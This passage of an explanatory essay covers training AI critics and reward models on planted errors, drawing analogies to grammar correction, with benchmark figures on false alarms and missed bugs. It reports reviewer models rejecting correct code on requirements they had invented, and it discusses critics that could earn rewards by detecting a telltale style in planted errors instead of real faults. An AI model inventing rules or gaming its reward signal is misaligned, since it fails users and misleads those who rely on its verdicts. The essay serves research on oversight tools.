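When training text contained more errors than learners make, correctors proposed more changes, including more wrong ones. If a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as in a security review, a developer can train a critic mostly on faulty answers. If people will ignore a critic that often raises false alarms, the training data needs more correct answers.

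False alarms are already the main problem for some AI reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge 114 correct and 114 faulty pieces of chip-design code. Together, the models rejected correct code 325 times and accepted faulty code 59 times. They based some of the wrong rejections on requirements they had invented. These models had no special training as critics, and training them on mostly faulty code would probably lead to more false alarms.

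A critic's precision will also fall if faulty answers are rarer in use than in its test. Flachs and colleagues saw this happen when they tried a grammar corrector on website text, where errors were rarer.

With reinforcement learning, a developer can also set the critic's caution through the rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that has to call a program correct or give an input on which it fails. Half the programs in the training data contain a planted bug. The model earns 0.3 for calling any program correct, r for an input that really exposes a bug, and nothing for a wrong accusation. If its chance of finding such an input is q, an accusation earns q × r on average, so it is worth making only when

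q > 0.3 / r

At r = 1, the model should report a fault when q is above 30%, and at r = 0.5, when q is above 60%. The share of faulty programs in the training data still matters, because a model trained on data where half the programs are faulty may overestimate q when fewer of them are.

Developers can also adjust a model after training. GECToR, for example, adds a bonus for leaving words unchanged. CriticGPT's search step has a similar setting, which rewards critiques that comment on more passages. Increasing this reward makes CriticGPT find more bugs but also produce more spurious complaints.

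### Check that each planted error is wrong

Invalid errors can teach a corrector to introduce mistakes into correct text, and Felice's corrector became more precise when the artificial errors had to fit the neighbouring words. Invalid errors could be worse for a critic trained by reinforcement learning, because training would reward the critic for flagging something that isn't wrong.

Programs are easier to check than sentences. *Honesty Is a Race* kept an altered program only if it failed at least one test that the original passed. Kong and colleagues started from tasks that agents had completed successfully and kept an altered run only if it failed.

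For mathematical reasoning, Chen and colleagues had a model finish the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. They accepted the altered step as wrong if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. This measures a step's effect on the final answer more than its correctness. A correct but confusing step might be accepted as an error, and a real error would be rejected if the model recovered from it. The critic therefore trains mainly on errors that keep the model from reaching the right answer.

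Even a failed test doesn't prove that code has a bug. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "faulty" pieces of chip code worked properly and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss. They came from code that models had written, so natural errors need checking too.

Llama's flawed Estonian errors trained correctors as well as GPT-3.5's cleaner ones, so the GEC evidence doesn't show that every planted error must be valid. But those correctors then trained on human data, and validity probably matters more for a critic that sees few natural errors.

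### Keep a sample of natural errors

In GEC, a small sample of natural errors can show which errors to plant or serve as data for a final round of training, and both uses seem to apply to critics. Choe and colleagues gained far more from their smallest sample by using it to generate errors than by using it for final training. Chen and colleagues used natural errors both to train the generator and for the critic's initial training.

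The third use of planted errors is testing, where they are a poor substitute for real ones. GPT-5.4 did much worse on a newspaper's real factual errors than on planted ones. In code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that the best model's F1 fell from 84.7 on artificial samples to 6.6 on real changes, but the real changes were about 20 times as long.

Mahmud's comparison is fairer because it used the same 42 chip designs for both kinds of error. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions at similar rates in the two tests (22% and 21%). Planted errors therefore gave a good estimate of false alarms but made the models look better at finding bugs than they were.

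CriticGPT's planted bugs had the opposite bias, since people found them harder than the natural ones. A developer can't correct a score on planted errors by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the difference depends on who planted the errors and how. Inspecting the errors may not reveal the difference. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones, but bugs that look natural individually can still differ as a group in type or difficulty.

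A test sample doesn't have to be large. With 100 natural errors, a measured detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. But if one answer in 20 is faulty, someone has to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors. Errors that reviewers happen to notice take less work to collect, but they will make the test too easy.

### Where the analogy is weak

Most grammar errors affect a few words, but a wrong assumption early in a proof can affect every later line. If a developer creates an artificial error by changing one step and leaving the rest alone, the following steps will contradict it, and a critic can find the error by looking for the contradiction without checking the reasoning. Realism in this respect therefore matters more for training critics than for grammar correction, because the rest of the answer has to fit the error.

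Developers can solve part of this problem by planting an error and redoing every step after it. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, did this with chains of logical deductions. They used a program to confirm that the altered step didn't follow from the earlier ones, then recomputed the later steps as if it were true. Training on 20,000 of these examples raised a model's average F1 on natural errors in mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2. That is still very low, and they didn't compare this training with training on isolated errors. Developers can also show the critic the solution only up to the step it has to judge, as Chen and colleagues did.

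Model errors also change faster than learners' errors. Russian speakers will probably keep leaving out English articles, but a new model may stop making its predecessor's mistakes. Training a model against a critic can change its errors too. In an experiment in *RLAC* (2025), a critic wrote test cases to expose errors in a model's code. When the critic stayed fixed, the share of its test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the model adapted. When the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%.

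This is a reason to put less effort into copying one model's errors in detail and more into covering many types of error and keeping the data up to date. However, language models' errors may be easier to copy than people's. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' mistakes in mathematics fall into tighter, more predictable groups than people's do. These groups may change with the next model, though.

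A generator that trains along with the critic can keep producing new errors. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, Chen and colleagues' generator learns to plant increasingly subtle ones. But the errors that fool a critic aren't necessarily ones that models make. Chen and colleagues also found that the generator and critic have to be fairly evenly matched. When the generator fooled the newest critic only 13% of the time, another round of training lowered the critic's score on ProcessBench from 76.8 to 72.0. Using an older critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time, raised it to 77.7 instead.

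Many model errors have no agreed correction. When an artificial error is added to a sentence in GEC, the original sentence serves as the correction, but people can disagree about how to repair a weak argument, or whether it needs repair. Planted errors tend to be clear-cut, because the person planting them has to know they are wrong. A critic trained on them gets little practice with doubtful cases, so realism matters more in open-ended work than in code or mathematics. The difference from grammar is smaller than it looks, because the CoNLL-2014 annotators also disagreed often about what was an error, and artificial errors still improved correctors on that test. A critic also doesn't need to supply the correction if it can explain the problem.

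Reinforcement learning could make realism either less or more important. A corrector trained by imitation learns the frequencies and patterns of errors in its training data. A critic rewarded for finding errors might learn to check answers more carefully, which would help with any kind of error. But if the planted errors share some other feature, such as a slightly different coding style, the critic can earn the same rewards by looking for that feature. McAleese and colleagues looked for such shared features by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the alterations left no obvious traces. Larger models did better, either because they could detect the bugs themselves or because they found subtler traces.

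Because critics write prose, they can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the faulty code but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of it. Planted errors help here even when they aren't realistic, because the developer knows what is wrong and can reward the critic only when it names that fault.
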